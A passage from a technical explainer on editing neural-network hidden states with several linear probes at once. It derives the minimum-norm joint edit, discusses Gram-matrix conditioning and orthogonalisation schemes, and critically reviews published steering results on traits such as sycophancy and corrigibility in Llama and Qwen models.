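It is also unclear whether one property needs so many rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares the 35 projections with a single projection based on class means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less, but the 35 projections did better on a standard test of biased associations.

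In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used repeated corrections to make two concept directions perpendicular while keeping both concepts. In each pass, they rotated word vectors by varying amounts, then measured the concept directions again. For gender and pleasantness, the dot product of the two directions fell from 0.029 to 0.007 after one pass, 0.002 after two and 0.000 after three.

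Repetition does not always converge, however. An older version of the rotation, which turns the vectors around the origin instead of a point central to the two concepts, raised the same dot product to 0.128 after one pass and 0.667 after ten. With three concepts, Aboagye and colleagues also warn against finishing one pair before starting on the third. Each pass has to include all three concepts, as in Kaczmarz's method.

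### What order does to a model's answers

The algebra so far describes probe readings, and a model's answers may change differently. Ogasawara and colleagues tested the effect of order on Llama 2 7B Chat with a method that sets the hidden state's position along a steering direction to a chosen value. This is the one-concept edit with the steering direction used as the probe normal. When they set two traits in turn, the second edit could partly undo the first.

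They measured the damage as sensitivity, which is how much the answers for one trait vary when the setting of another trait changes. A trait's score is the average gap between the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the trait and the answer that doesn't. At each of 17 settings of the measured trait, they varied the other trait over nine settings and took the standard deviation of the score. Sensitivity is the average of these standard deviations, and lower is better.

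Ogasawara and colleagues compared plain addition, setting the measured trait first, setting it second, and changing coordinates so that the order doesn't matter. The first row below averages ten measurements on five pairs of traits whose directions overlap strongly.

| Measured trait / other trait | Cosine | Plain addition | Set first | Set second | New coordinates, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
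| Average of overlapping pairs | 0.62–0.87 | 1.508 | 0.975 | 0.355 | 0.827 |
| Power / coordination | 0.87 | 2.166 | 1.492 | 0.137 | 1.112 |
| Coordination / power | 0.87 | 1.244 | 0.862 | 0.102 | 0.678 |
| Power / wealth | 0.73 | 1.462 | 0.631 | 0.597 | 0.602 |
| Corrigibility / wealth | 0.30 | 1.290 | 0.529 | 0.745 | 0.600 |
| Wealth / myopia | 0.03 | 0.571 | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.223 |

On average, the trait set second is much better protected, as the algebra predicts. But this advantage comes mainly from pairs among power, coordination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For power and wealth, order made almost no difference despite a cosine of 0.73. For corrigibility and wealth, the measured trait was more sensitive when set second. Overlap therefore doesn't reliably predict how much order affects the answers.

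The trait set second still has an average sensitivity of 0.355, even though its position along its own direction is exactly the same whatever happens to the other trait. The remaining variation must come from other changes to the hidden state.

The order-free figure of 0.827 is higher than the mean of the two orders, 0.665. A sequential edit of two traits always puts one first and one second, so averaged over both traits it does better than the change of coordinates. For instance, editing coordination first and power second gives sensitivities of 0.862 for coordination and 0.137 for power, against 0.678 and 1.112 in the new coordinates. With the new coordinates, however, nobody has to choose which trait to sacrifice, and the worse-protected trait usually does somewhat better. The same ranking holds when the score is the share of questions on which the model prefers the answer that shows the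 trait.

Ghasemi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on the order of edits, using Llama-3.2-3B. Each edit rotates the hidden state towards a trait without changing its length, so it does not set a reading exactly. The parallel variants compute both rotations from the original state and add or average the changes. The sequential variants apply one rotation and then apply the other to the result. The perpendicular variants also drop the part of the second change that lies in the first trait's steering plane. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

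| Variant | Empathy | Sycophancy | Concise | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.75 | 1.94 | 5.75 | 7.50 |
| Parallel, sum | 6.88 | 1.88 | 6.06 | 7.63 |
| Parallel, mean | 7.25 | 2.00 | 6.13 | 7.69 |
| Sequential, left trait first | 6.75 | 1.88 | 6.00 | 7.69 |
| Sequential, right trait first | 7.31 | 2.00 | 5.75 | 7.31 |
| Perpendicular, left trait first | 7.56 | 2.00 | 6.13 | 7.44 |
| Perpendicular, right trait first | 7.25 | 2.00 | 5.94 | 7.44 |

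The table covers two experiments, one with empathy and sycophancy and one with concise and expert. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude from the first that the last trait in the sequence dominates. Empathy did rise when it came last, but sycophancy did not. In the second, "concise" gained 0.25 when it came first and nothing when it came last, which is the opposite of what their conclusion predicts.

Most of these differences are probably too small to interpret. Every score in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, up to rounding, which suggests that each is an average over only 16 answers. A difference of 0.06 would then amount to one point on one answer. The clearest result is that none of the variants moved sycophancy, whereas ORBIT's single joint rotation raised sycophancy to 3.44 and empathy to 8.75. We can learn more from this about how weak these particular rotations are than about the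 effect of order.

### When a sequential edit is good enough

One pass is enough when the normals are nearly perpendicular. With a cosine of 0.1 and wanted changes of +1 and −1, the first concept's reading ends up 0.11 off target. The probes that Pan and colleagues trained for four values had cosines below 0.20, so the same changes to any two of them would leave the first reading less than 0.24 off. Small misses can add up over many concepts, so it is worth recomputing all the readings at the end.

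A single pass can also be reasonable when one concept clearly matters more than the others. If the doctor insists that the edema reading be right and treats the fracture as secondary, edema should be corrected last. This protects only one concept, so if the held effusion reading must be exact too, no order can guarantee both.

In other cases, one can repeat the cycle until all the readings are close enough to their targets. Each correction needs only a dot product and an addition, so even 50 cycles over a few probes take little compute compared with running the network. Repeating the cycle is most useful when requirements are added one at a time or when there are too many to handle together.

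## Solving for all the target readings at once

Repeating the cycle of corrections eventually leads to the smallest edit that meets all the requirements. With linear probes, one can also compute that edit directly. Put the normals of the k target and held probes into a matrix W, one per row, and list the wanted changes in a vector r. The entry in r is t − s for a target concept and 0 for a held concept, while free concepts appear in neither W nor r. The problem is then to

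minimise ‖δ‖² subject to Wδ = r,

and if the normals are independent (none is a combination of the others), the solution is

δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹r.

The matrix in the brackets, WWᵀ, is the Gram matrix G.

### Where the formula comes from

Lagrange's method for problems of this kind attaches an unknown number, called a multiplier, to each condition. With the multipliers collected in a vector a, the function to study is

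L = ½‖δ‖² − a·(Wδ − r).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to δ is zero, which gives δ = Wᵀa. The smallest edit is therefore a weighted sum of the probe normals, with the multipliers a as the weights. Substituting this into the conditions Wδ = r gives WWᵀa = r. With G = WWᵀ, this is Ga = r, so a = G⁻¹r.

δ is the shortest edit that meets the conditions. As with a single concept, any other edit that meets them is δ plus a step perpendicular to every normal, and that step adds length.

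The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector r contains the desired changes in the readings. Multiplying by G⁻¹ gives the amount of each normal needed to produce those changes, accounting for how each normal affects the other readings. Multiplying by Wᵀ scales each normal by its amount and adds them up. The plain sum of single-concept edits skips the multiplication by G⁻¹ and uses rᵢ/‖wᵢ‖² as the amounts.

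The order of the concepts does not affect the edit. Reordering them rearranges the rows of W and the entries of r and a in the same way, so the sum of the aᵢwᵢ stays the same. If the normals are perpendicular, G is diagonal, with entries ‖wᵢ‖², and the formula reduces to the sum of the single-concept edits.

The mathematics is old and has quite different uses. *Kernel Memory Networks* (2022) solves the same problem to find the smallest weights that let a neuron reproduce a set of stored patterns, and *FBFM* (2026) uses the same matrix to adjust a generated prediction to fit measurements.

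### The examples solved

In the numerical example, the edit must change the reading of concept 1 by +1 and that of concept 2 by −1, while keeping the reading of concept 3 fixed. The first joint edit below leaves concept 3 unconstrained, to show what difference the constraint makes.

| Edit | Amounts of the normals | δ | Length | Readings 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1, −1 | (0.2, −0.6, 0) | 0.63 | 0.2, −0.2, −0.36 |
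| Joint, concept 3 free | 5, −5 | (1, −3, 0) | 3.16 | 1, −1, −1.8 |
| Joint, concept 3 held | 7.25, −7.81, 2.81 | (1, −3, 2.25) | 3.88 | 1, −1, 0 |

Adding the hold makes the edit 23% longer and brings all three readings to their targets. The amounts are large because the first two normals mostly cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

In the doctor's case, r is (−6, 3, 0) and the joint edit is (−4.5, −1.5, 4.5). The new hidden state is (−1.5, −1.5, 3.5), with readings of −3 for edema, 2 for fracture and 2 for pleural effusion, as requested. The edit has length 6.54. Without the constraint on effusion, it would be only slightly shorter, at 6.48, and the effusion reading would fall to 1.

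Each multiplier is the rate at which ½‖δ‖² grows as the corresponding entry of r increases, so the multipliers show in advance which conditions most increase the size of the edit. The multiplier for held concept 3 is 2.81, so letting its reading fall by 0.1 would reduce ½‖δ‖² by about 0.28, from 7.53. In the doctor's case, the multiplier for effusion is only 0.75, while ½‖δ‖² is 21.4.

Both examples place three independent conditions on a state of three numbers, so only one edit meets them and the minimisation has no effect. With three such conditions on a state of 4,096 numbers, 4,093 dimensions remain free, and the minimisation selects one edit from the many that meet the conditions.

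### The price of separating similar concepts

Substituting the solution into ‖δ‖² gives the squared length of the edit,

‖δ‖² = rᵀG⁻¹r.

For two unit normals with cosine ρ, the squared length of the smallest edit is 2/(1 − ρ) if one reading must rise by 1 and the other must fall by 1, 2/(1 + ρ) if both must rise by 1, and 1/(1 − ρ²) if one must rise by 1 while the other is held fixed.

| Cosine ρ | Both rise | One rises, one held | One rises, one falls |
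|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.67 | 3.16 |
| 0.87 | 1.03 | 2.03 | 3.92 |
| 0.95 | 1.01 | 3.20 | 6.32 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 7.09 | 14.14 |

An edit along the part that the two normals share can raise both readings, but only the difference w₁ − w₂ can move them apart. The squared length of that difference is 2(1 − ρ), so for similar concepts the edit needs a large multiple of a short vector. If the cosine ρ is negative, moving the readings apart takes a smaller edit than moving them together.

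A long edit moves the hidden state further from the states the network normally produces. When two concepts' probe directions have a cosine of 0.87, separating the concepts takes an edit almost four times as long as changing either one alone. The formula meets the targets however long the edit has to be, so whoever uses it has to decide how long an edit can be without disrupting the network.

### When no edit meets every target

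An exact solution exists for every r only if the probe normals are linearly independent, which is also the condition for G to be invertible. If a linear combination of the normals is zero, an exact solution requires the same combination of the wanted changes to be zero. For example, two probes with the same normal must have the same wanted change.

If there are more conditions than numbers in the hidden state, some conditions must depend on others. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) used 3,736 bins to describe an object's position, but the hidden state had only 512 numbers. The edit failed, though the probes for those bins were also inaccurate, so dependence may not have been the only reason.

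Mutually exclusive labels can also make the normals dependent. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a language-model-style network trained on the board game Othello. Their linear probe has three normals for each of the 64 squares, one for "empty" and one for each player's pieces. A softmax turns the three scores into probabilities, which stay the same if the same number is added to all three scores. If training also penalises the squared size of the weights, the three normals sum to zero, and no edit can raise one score while holding the other two fixed. An edit can instead set conditions on two differences between scores for each square. These differences determine the probabilities, so the full board needs 128 conditions instead of 192.

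Separate yes-or-no probes for mutually exclusive concepts usually have linearly independent normals. The formula will then return an edit that makes both probes read "present", even if no real input could produce such a state.

When the normals are dependent, the pseudoinverse W⁺ replaces WᵀG⁻¹. The edit W⁺r is the shortest one that minimizes the sum of the squared misses in the readings. If the targets are compatible, the misses are zero. The edit still lies in the span of the normals, because WᵀG⁺W projects onto that span even when G has no inverse. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses this identity in one of its proofs.

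This compromise differs from the one that small repeated corrections reach. Suppose one probe has the normal (1, 0, 0) and a target of +1, while another has (2, 0, 0) and a target of −2, both with zero offsets. The targets require the first number of the hidden state to be +1 and −1. Small repeated corrections end near 0, halfway between the two surfaces. The pseudoinverse sets the number to −0.6, because the same distance from the surface produces twice the reading error for the probe with the longer normal. Dividing each probe's normal, offset and target by the length of its normal makes the two answers agree.

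Software returns W⁺r without a warning when the targets are incompatible. Most routines also treat very small singular values of W as zero, which can silently drop a requirement that separates two nearly identical concepts. Comparing Wδ with r afterwards is therefore important.

### Nearly dependent normals

Near-dependence is probably the more common problem, and the eigenvalues of G measure it. Each eigenvector of G is a combination of reading changes, and producing one unit of that combination takes an edit of length 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. With two unit normals, the eigenvalue is 1 + ρ for moving both readings together and 1 − ρ for moving them apart.

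Thirty random unit normals in 256 dimensions provide a benchmark. Random-matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of their G lie roughly between (1 − √(30/256))² and (1 + √(30/256))², or 0.43 and 1.80. A unit change in the readings then takes an edit between 0.75 and 1.52 long, so even the hardest combination of changes needs only a modest edit.

Trained probes may do worse than random directions, because related concepts tend to have related normals. Pan and colleagues report a condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, of 1.75 for their four probes in Llama-3.1-8B. Four random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would typically give about 1.07. The contrast directions for the same four values had a condition number of 16.4.

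In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the condition number of the Gram matrix of the contrast directions was 24.4 for four values and 330 for twelve. With twelve unit vectors, the matrix's eigenvalues sum to 12, so the largest is at most 12 and the smallest is at most 12/330, or about 0.036. The hardest change of unit length in the twelve readings therefore needs an edit at least 5.2 long.

Small eigenvalues also magnify errors in the probes, which are estimates from a limited set of examples. Suppose that each of two estimated unit normals is off by a vector of length 0.1, with the two errors perpendicular to each other and to both true normals. An edit that moves the estimated readings by +1 and −1 should widen the gap between them by 2. Along the true normals, the gap widens by only

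2 × 2(1 − ρ)/(2(1 − ρ) + 0.02).

The edit achieves 99% of the requested change when the normals are perpendicular, 93% when their cosine is 0.87, and only 50% when it is 0.99. At 0.99, estimation errors contribute as much to the difference between the estimated normals as the concepts do. The probes used for the edit would still show both targets met exactly.

A penalty can dampen the effect of the small eigenvalues, but the edit then misses its targets slightly. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that the strength of this damping was crucial when recovering structured information from a hidden state with a pseudoinverse. Better probe data, or merging two concepts that the probes can barely distinguish, addresses the cause of the small eigenvalues.

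### Procedure and cost

The whole method fits in a few lines:

```
once for each set of target and held probes:
    W = their normals, one per row
    b = their offsets
    G = W Wᵀ
    check the smallest eigenvalue of G

for each hidden state z:
    s = W z + b
    r = t − s for target concepts, 0 for held concepts
    solve G a = r
    z_new = z + Wᵀ a
    check W z_new + b
```

Building G takes about k²d multiplications, and preparing it for solving takes on the order of k³. Both steps are done once for each set of probes. Each hidden state then needs kd multiplications for the readings, about k² for the solve and another kd for the edit, which is about as much work as one cycle of correcting the readings one at a time.

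For ten probes on a state of 4,096 numbers, the edit takes about 82,000 multiplications. A language model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion to process one token, so the edit adds about 0.001%. G can be reused for new targets if the constrained probes stay the same.

### Published uses

Few published papers apply this exact formula to several probes, and closed-form edits mostly handle one reading at a time. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) derives the smallest change that raises a model's attention to an image to a required level. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) looks for the nearest state at which one probe has a given reading, which is again the one-concept edit when distance is measured in the ordinary way.

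Work on Othello has changed several readings at once, but mostly with tuned strengths. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) flips a square by adding a scaled probe vector at every layer. To change several squares, Lee and colleagues add one unit-length probe vector per square and, for each test position, try every combination of ten strengths per vector, which makes 1,000 combinations for three squares. The resulting move predictions had almost no errors, so a plain sum can work when there is enough compute to search for the strengths. Solving Ga = r gives the strengths that produce the requested readings directly, but these may not produce the best move predictions.

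Brodjian and colleagues give the clearest example of the joint formula in use. They rescale each number in the hidden state to unit spread, then apply W⁺ to the difference between the target and current readings. They try multiples of this edit and report the best setting.

On Othello, the edit is meant to flip one piece and leave the probe readings for the other 63 squares unchanged. The researchers scored the predicted moves on a scale from −1 (matching the original board) to +1 (matching the edited board). The score rose from −0.93 to +0.82. Flipping two pieces at once gave +0.74 on boards that can occur in a legal game and +0.72 on boards that cannot.

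The same method failed in Rayworld, a simulated plane in which two discs move and the network's only input is a row of pixels. The probes read eight numbers, the position and velocity coordinates of the two discs. Moving one disc is a joint edit that changes its two position coordinates and holds the other six numbers fixed. At full strength, the edit produced exactly the requested probe readings, but the predicted image hardly changed to match, and the best score was −0.10. A small network trained to produce a whole hidden state from the eight numbers reached +0.59, so states with roughly the right effect existed, but moving along the probe normals did not reach them.

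Better probes would not necessarily have improved the edit. In an Othello variant where pieces never flip and each square always gets the same colour, the probes were perfect, but the edit scored −0.95. Changing the network's training did help in an eight-pixel version of Rayworld, where the score rose from +0.21 to +0.55 when the network had to form its hidden state before receiving the viewpoint for the next image. This suggests that the joint edit works best when training encourages the network to compute its output from the probed properties.

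In language models, the closest match is the correction by Pan and colleagues, who use the same formula with steering directions in place of probe normals. It sets how far the edit moves the state along each direction without using the current readings, and it sets that distance to zero for the values to protect. On Llama-3.2-3B, the correction raised the gap between the target value and the others from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points with four values, and from −3.5 to +9.0 with eight. The gains were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, between 2 and 5 points for the contrast directions.

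With four values, most of the improvement came from a drop in the protected values. Their share of comparisons won against unsteered answers fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the target's share rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. The protected values were therefore less prominent than in the unsteered answers, even though the edit had no component along their directions.

The correction did worse than plain addition at raising social justice and concern for future generations together, two directions with a cosine of 0.87. On 50 questions, the gap was 3.5 points with the correction and 15.5 without it. By Pan and colleagues' Gram matrix, the correction adds roughly 0.8 and 0.7 of the two requested directions and subtracts about 1.0 of the direction for technology and economics, which the request held at zero. They attribute such failures to the large opposing amounts needed to separate nearly parallel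 directions, but raising both readings together doesn't require such amounts.

Plain addition also moved the state 0.94 along each requested direction, because each vector moved it along the other's direction too, while the corrected edit moved it by exactly the 0.5 requested. A fairer test would move the state equally far along the two target directions with both methods and let the technology and economics readings change freely.

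## What it means to make concept directions orthogonal

Many papers deal with interference by making the concept directions orthogonal (perpendicular). They do this in several different ways, not all of which stop an edit to one concept from changing another concept's reading. To keep the second concept's reading unchanged, the edit direction v₁ must be perpendicular to that concept's probe normal w₂, not to its steering direction v₂.

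In the numerical example, w₁ is (1, 0, 0) and w₂ is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose we keep w₁ as the first edit direction and, for the second, subtract from w₂ the part that lies along w₁, which leaves (0, 0.6, 0). The two edit directions are now perpendicular, so moving along the second no longer changes reading 1, but moving along the first still changes reading 2 by 0.8 per unit.

To protect both readings, the first direction must also change, to (0.36, −0.48, 0). The cosine between the two edit directions is then −0.8. Suppose two probes overlap, and each edit stays within the span of their normals and leaves the other probe's reading unchanged. The cosine between the edit directions is then the negative of the cosine between the normals, so the edits are not perpendicular.

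### Projecting held concepts out of the edit

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, wanted to make a generated face look older without also making it look male. Their image generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. For unit normals, they edit along

v = w₁ − (w₁·w₂)w₂,

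which is the first normal with its projection onto the second removed. Since w₂·v is zero, reading 2 stays the same. If the normals have cosine ρ, each unit of v raises reading 1 by 1 − ρ² instead of 1.

In the numerical example, v is (0.36, −0.48, 0) and raises reading 1 by only 0.36. Dividing v by 0.36 gives (1, −1.33, 0), the smallest edit that raises reading 1 by 1 and leaves reading 2 unchanged. The projected edit therefore differs only in strength from the joint edit for one target and one held concept. The scaled edit does not hold concept 3, whose reading falls by 0.8.

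With several held concepts, the projection has to remove the whole space spanned by their normals, as *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) specifies. Subtracting a separate projection for each held normal works only if those normals are perpendicular to one another. In the example, w₁ is perpendicular to w₃, so the separate subtraction for concept 3 removes nothing, and v still lowers reading 3 by 0.29. Projecting out both held normals together gives (0.26, −0.35, 0.26), which leaves both held readings unchanged and raises reading 1 by 0.26.

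The method also works for several targets. One projects each target's normal to make it orthogonal to all the other constrained normals, scales each result to produce the wanted change in its concept, and adds the results. For concepts 1 and 2, this gives (1, −1.33, 0) − (0, 1.67, 0) = (1, −3, 0), the same joint edit as before.

To find the normals for faces, Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 images and scored them with a separate classifier for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They then trained linear classifiers on the generator's 512 input numbers, using the faces with the most extreme scores. In a generator called PGGAN, the cosine between normals was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. The normals for pose and smile were nearly perpendicular to all the others.

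Removing overlaps of this size makes an edit only slightly longer. An age edit that holds gender fixed needs to be 15% longer than one that doesn't, and an eyeglasses edit that holds both age and gender fixed needs to be 19% longer.

On 2,000 generated faces, moving along the unprojected age normal raised the image classifier's score for age by 0.50, for male gender by 0.35 and for eyeglasses by 0.08. Shen and colleagues did not report such scores for the projected edits. Their evidence is a set of pictures in which a face ages without becoming male, or gains eyeglasses without changing age or gender. In one picture, the hair blends into the background. Projection guarantees that the probe readings for the held attributes stay fixed, but we don't know how much those attributes changed in the images overall.

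Moving along the eyeglasses normal also raised the age score considerably, but moving along the age normal barely affected the eyeglasses score. The cosine between two unit normals is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference.

Another generator, StyleGAN, first converts its random input into an intermediate code. In that code, almost all the normals were perpendicular to each other, yet moving along the age normal still raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20. Projection cannot fix this because there is almost no overlap to remove. Shen and colleagues suggest that the generator learned an age direction that includes eyeglasses. If so, the eyeglasses probe misses part of what makes glasses appear, and holding its output fixed does not keep glasses out of the image.

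### Changing to concept coordinates

Ogasawara and colleagues use the word "orthogonalize" for a change of coordinates. Put k independent steering directions into the columns of a matrix U. The part of the hidden state in their span is a weighted sum of them, and the weights are the concept coordinates:

c = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀz.

To edit the state, one replaces c with the wanted coordinates c′ and rebuilds:

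z′ = z + U(c′ − c).

Everything outside the span of the steering directions stays the same. In the new coordinates, each steering direction has its own axis, so changing one coordinate does not change the others.

In the original hidden state, however, changing only coordinate j moves the state along uⱼ, just as ordinary steering does, so the reading of another concept i still changes by wᵢ·uⱼ per unit. In the doctor's case, the steering directions are the three probe normals, and the state (3, 0, −1) has coordinates 2, −2 and 1. Suppose the doctor changes the edema coordinate from 2 to −2.

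| Concept | Coordinate before | Coordinate after | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 2 | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| Fracture | −2 | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| Pleural effusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The effusion coordinate has not moved, but the probability of effusion has fallen from 0.88 to 0.12.

When the steering directions are the probe normals and the offsets are zero, the Gram matrix G converts coordinates c into readings s = Gc. In the numerical example, readings of +1 and −1 require coordinates of +5 and −5, the amounts given by the joint formula. Coordinates of +1 and −1 give only the plain sum.

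Coordinates can still be the right thing to edit. Each coordinate is the reading of a linear probe whose normal is a row of the pseudoinverse U⁺. In the two-channel brain recording, if the two patterns are the steering directions, these rows are exactly the ideal probes for the signal and the heartbeat, so readings and coordinates agree. For trained probes and steering directions in a network, one can check how close they come to this agreement by comparing WU with the identity matrix.

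Ogasawara and colleagues shift and scale each coordinate so that examples with the trait average +1 and examples without it average −1. In practice, they replace these means with the ends of the range over which the trait's score rises steadily. They then set the coordinate to a requested value.

The experiment tested how much control over one trait remains when a second is also steered. It fixed the second trait at −1 or +1 and varied the first from −1 to +1. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the first trait, so a larger range means more control. The table shows averages over pairs of traits whose directions overlap strongly. Its rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

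| Score | Second trait | Plain addition | Set without new coordinates | Set in concept coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, gap between answer scores | −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2, gap between answer scores | +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Llama 2, share of questions | −1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 2, share of questions | +1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, gap between answer scores | −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
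| Qwen3-8B, gap between answer scores | +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Written answers, judged from 0 to 10 | −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Written answers, judged from 0 to 10 | +1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |

In the first two rows, most of the improvement over plain addition comes from setting values instead of adding fixed amounts. When the second trait is at −1, the change of coordinates gives no further improvement on average, but it brings the ranges of the two traits in a pair closer together. With coordination at −1, the range for power falls from 4.65 to 3.27, and with power at −1, the range for coordination rises from 0.96 to 1.97.

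The other rows do not all show the same pattern. On Qwen3-8B, plain addition has the widest range when the second trait is at +1. In written answers, setting values without the new coordinates barely moves the traits, though it roughly doubled the range of the answer scores on Llama 2. Ogasawara and colleagues describe the results for written answers as roughly similar and do not explain this gap.

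#### The puzzle of the warmth scores

When the aim was to make Llama 2 warmer and less sycophantic, warmth was 30.0% with plain addition, 42.0% with an "orthogonal" version of addition, and 43.0% with setting concept coordinates. Sycophancy was 51.5% in all three cases. The gap between the two kinds of addition is odd, because adding fixed amounts in concept coordinates and plain addition both produce z + Σaⱼuⱼ. With equal amounts, the model should give the same answers.

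The orthogonal version must therefore differ in some other way, which Ogasawara and colleagues do not define. It may take smaller steps, since one unit in the rescaled coordinates is half the distance between the class means, while plain steering adds the whole distance. But halving the steps should also have weakened the effect on sycophancy, and the sycophancy score did not change.

An appendix suggests projection instead, because it describes removing sycophancy from warmth. This would weaken the push along the warmth direction, so it does not obviously explain a higher warmth score either. Removing warmth from the sycophancy vector would explain it better. Either way, we can't count the 12-point gain as evidence for changing coordinates.

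All these warmth scores are below the unsteered score of 61.5%. Ogasawara and colleagues also found almost no training examples in the region of the hidden state that should correspond to warmth without sycophancy. An edit can set the coordinates to any combination, including ones that the network rarely or never produces.

#### Coordinates with a very large dictionary

*PaCE* (2024) applies a related idea to a dictionary of thousands of concept directions. Because there are more directions than numbers in the hidden state, many sets of coordinates describe the same state. PaCE picks a sparse set, in which most coordinates are zero, by penalising the size of the coordinates while keeping the reconstruction close to the original. It then subtracts the contributions of the concepts marked as undesirable.

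A large dictionary can prevent some misattribution. If it contains a direction for a harmless concept related to the undesirable one, that direction can account for part of the hidden state that a shorter list might have assigned to the undesirable concept. But each subtraction still moves the state along a concept direction, which can change the reading of any probe whose direction is not orthogonal to it.

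### Rotating within a shared subspace

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, makes a single rotation for all the requested traits. For each trait k, it starts with a plane spanned by two directions. One is bₖ, the difference of class means scaled to length one. The other is the main direction in which the differences between paired examples vary around their mean. The planes for K traits together span a subspace of up to 2K dimensions.

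At each token, the method splits the hidden state into a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it, z = z_in + z_out. It then computes

gₖ = max(0, −bₖ·z),

t = Σgₖbₖ / ‖Σgₖbₖ‖,

z′ = ‖z_in‖t + z_out.

The gate gₖ is positive only if the state points away from trait k. The target direction t is a mixture of the traits that need correcting, weighted towards those that are further off. The last line turns the inside part to point along t and puts the state back together. If all the gates are zero, the state does not change.

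The edit keeps the length of the hidden state because it preserves the length of z_in and leaves z_out unchanged. But it does not set any trait to a chosen value. After the edit, the projection onto trait k is ‖z_in‖(bₖ·t), which depends on how much of the state lay in the subspace.

The edit can also undo a trait that was already satisfied. Suppose two traits have perpendicular directions and the state's projections onto them are −1 and 3, with nothing else in the subspace. Only the first gate is open, so t = b₁ and the projections become 3.16 and 0. The second projection drops to 0 even though the directions are perpendicular. For "concise" and "expert", whose directions had a cosine of −0.45 at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, correcting only one trait would leave the other's projection at −0.45‖z_in‖, however high it was before.

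ORBIT edits the state at two points in every block of the network, so a later rotation may restore the lost trait, but it may also undo the first correction.

When only one gate is open, the strength of the rotation does not depend on the size of the misalignment, because scaling t to length one removes the size of the gate. A projection of −0.01 triggers the same full rotation as one of −3, while a projection of +0.01 triggers none. Ghasemi and colleagues describe the strength of the correction as proportional to the misalignment, which is not true of the rotation in this case.

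An optional boost depends on the size of the gates. After the rotation, it adds a multiple of each active trait's mean difference, so the edit no longer preserves length. Most of the increase in trait scores seems to come from the boost. Across pairs of personality traits on Qwen-2.5-7B, the average trait score was 2.13 without steering (plain addition at zero strength), 2.43 with the rotation alone, and 3.51 with the calibrated boost.

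#### Results for one to three traits

An average score can look good when one trait improves a lot and another gets worse. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore introduce the geometric gain. If Δₖ is the change in the score of trait k, then apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability,

gain = ±(|Δ₁| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K),

with a plus sign if every trait improved and a minus sign otherwise. Improvements of 4 and 0.25 have an average of about 2.1 but a geometric gain of only 1.

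The measure makes less sense for failures. Changes of +4 and −0.25 give a score of −1, while changes of +1 and −0.25 give −0.5, so a larger improvement in the first trait lowers the score.

The benchmarks cover five conversational tones and five personality traits, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the geometric gain for one, two and three traits.

| Model and benchmark | Plain addition | ORBIT |
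|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 2.52, 0.44, −0.13 | 2.76, 0.81, 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, personality | 2.30, 0.49, 0.11 | 4.36, 2.32, 0.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 3.31, 1.18, −0.02 | 3.30, 1.42, 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, personality | 2.84, 0.23, 0.06 | 3.13, 1.29, 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 2.54, 0.26, −0.07 | 2.94, 0.92, 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, personality | 1.83, 0.99, 0.99 | 2.52, 1.67, 1.22 |

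ORBIT has a positive gain in all 18 settings and beats plain addition in all but one. It also beats K-Steering, which uses a trained nonlinear classifier, in every setting. The gains still shrink quickly as traits are added.

The positive gains do not confirm that all the requested traits improve together, although Ghasemi and colleagues say they do. With three tones on Llama-3.2-3B, the gain was 0.02, but the weakest tone fell by 0.99 points and only 48% of the requested tones improved. On the other two models, plain addition's average scores for three tones were slightly higher than ORBIT's.

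It is also hard to tell how much the shared subspace contributes. ORBIT edits every layer, while plain addition edits only one, and Ghasemi and colleagues think this explains much of ORBIT's advantage on traits that are hard to steer. Simpler ways of combining rotations are a better comparison. For empathy and sycophancy, the joint version was clearly better than these. For "concise" and "expert", it scored 6.38 and 7.69, barely better than averaging the separate rotations.

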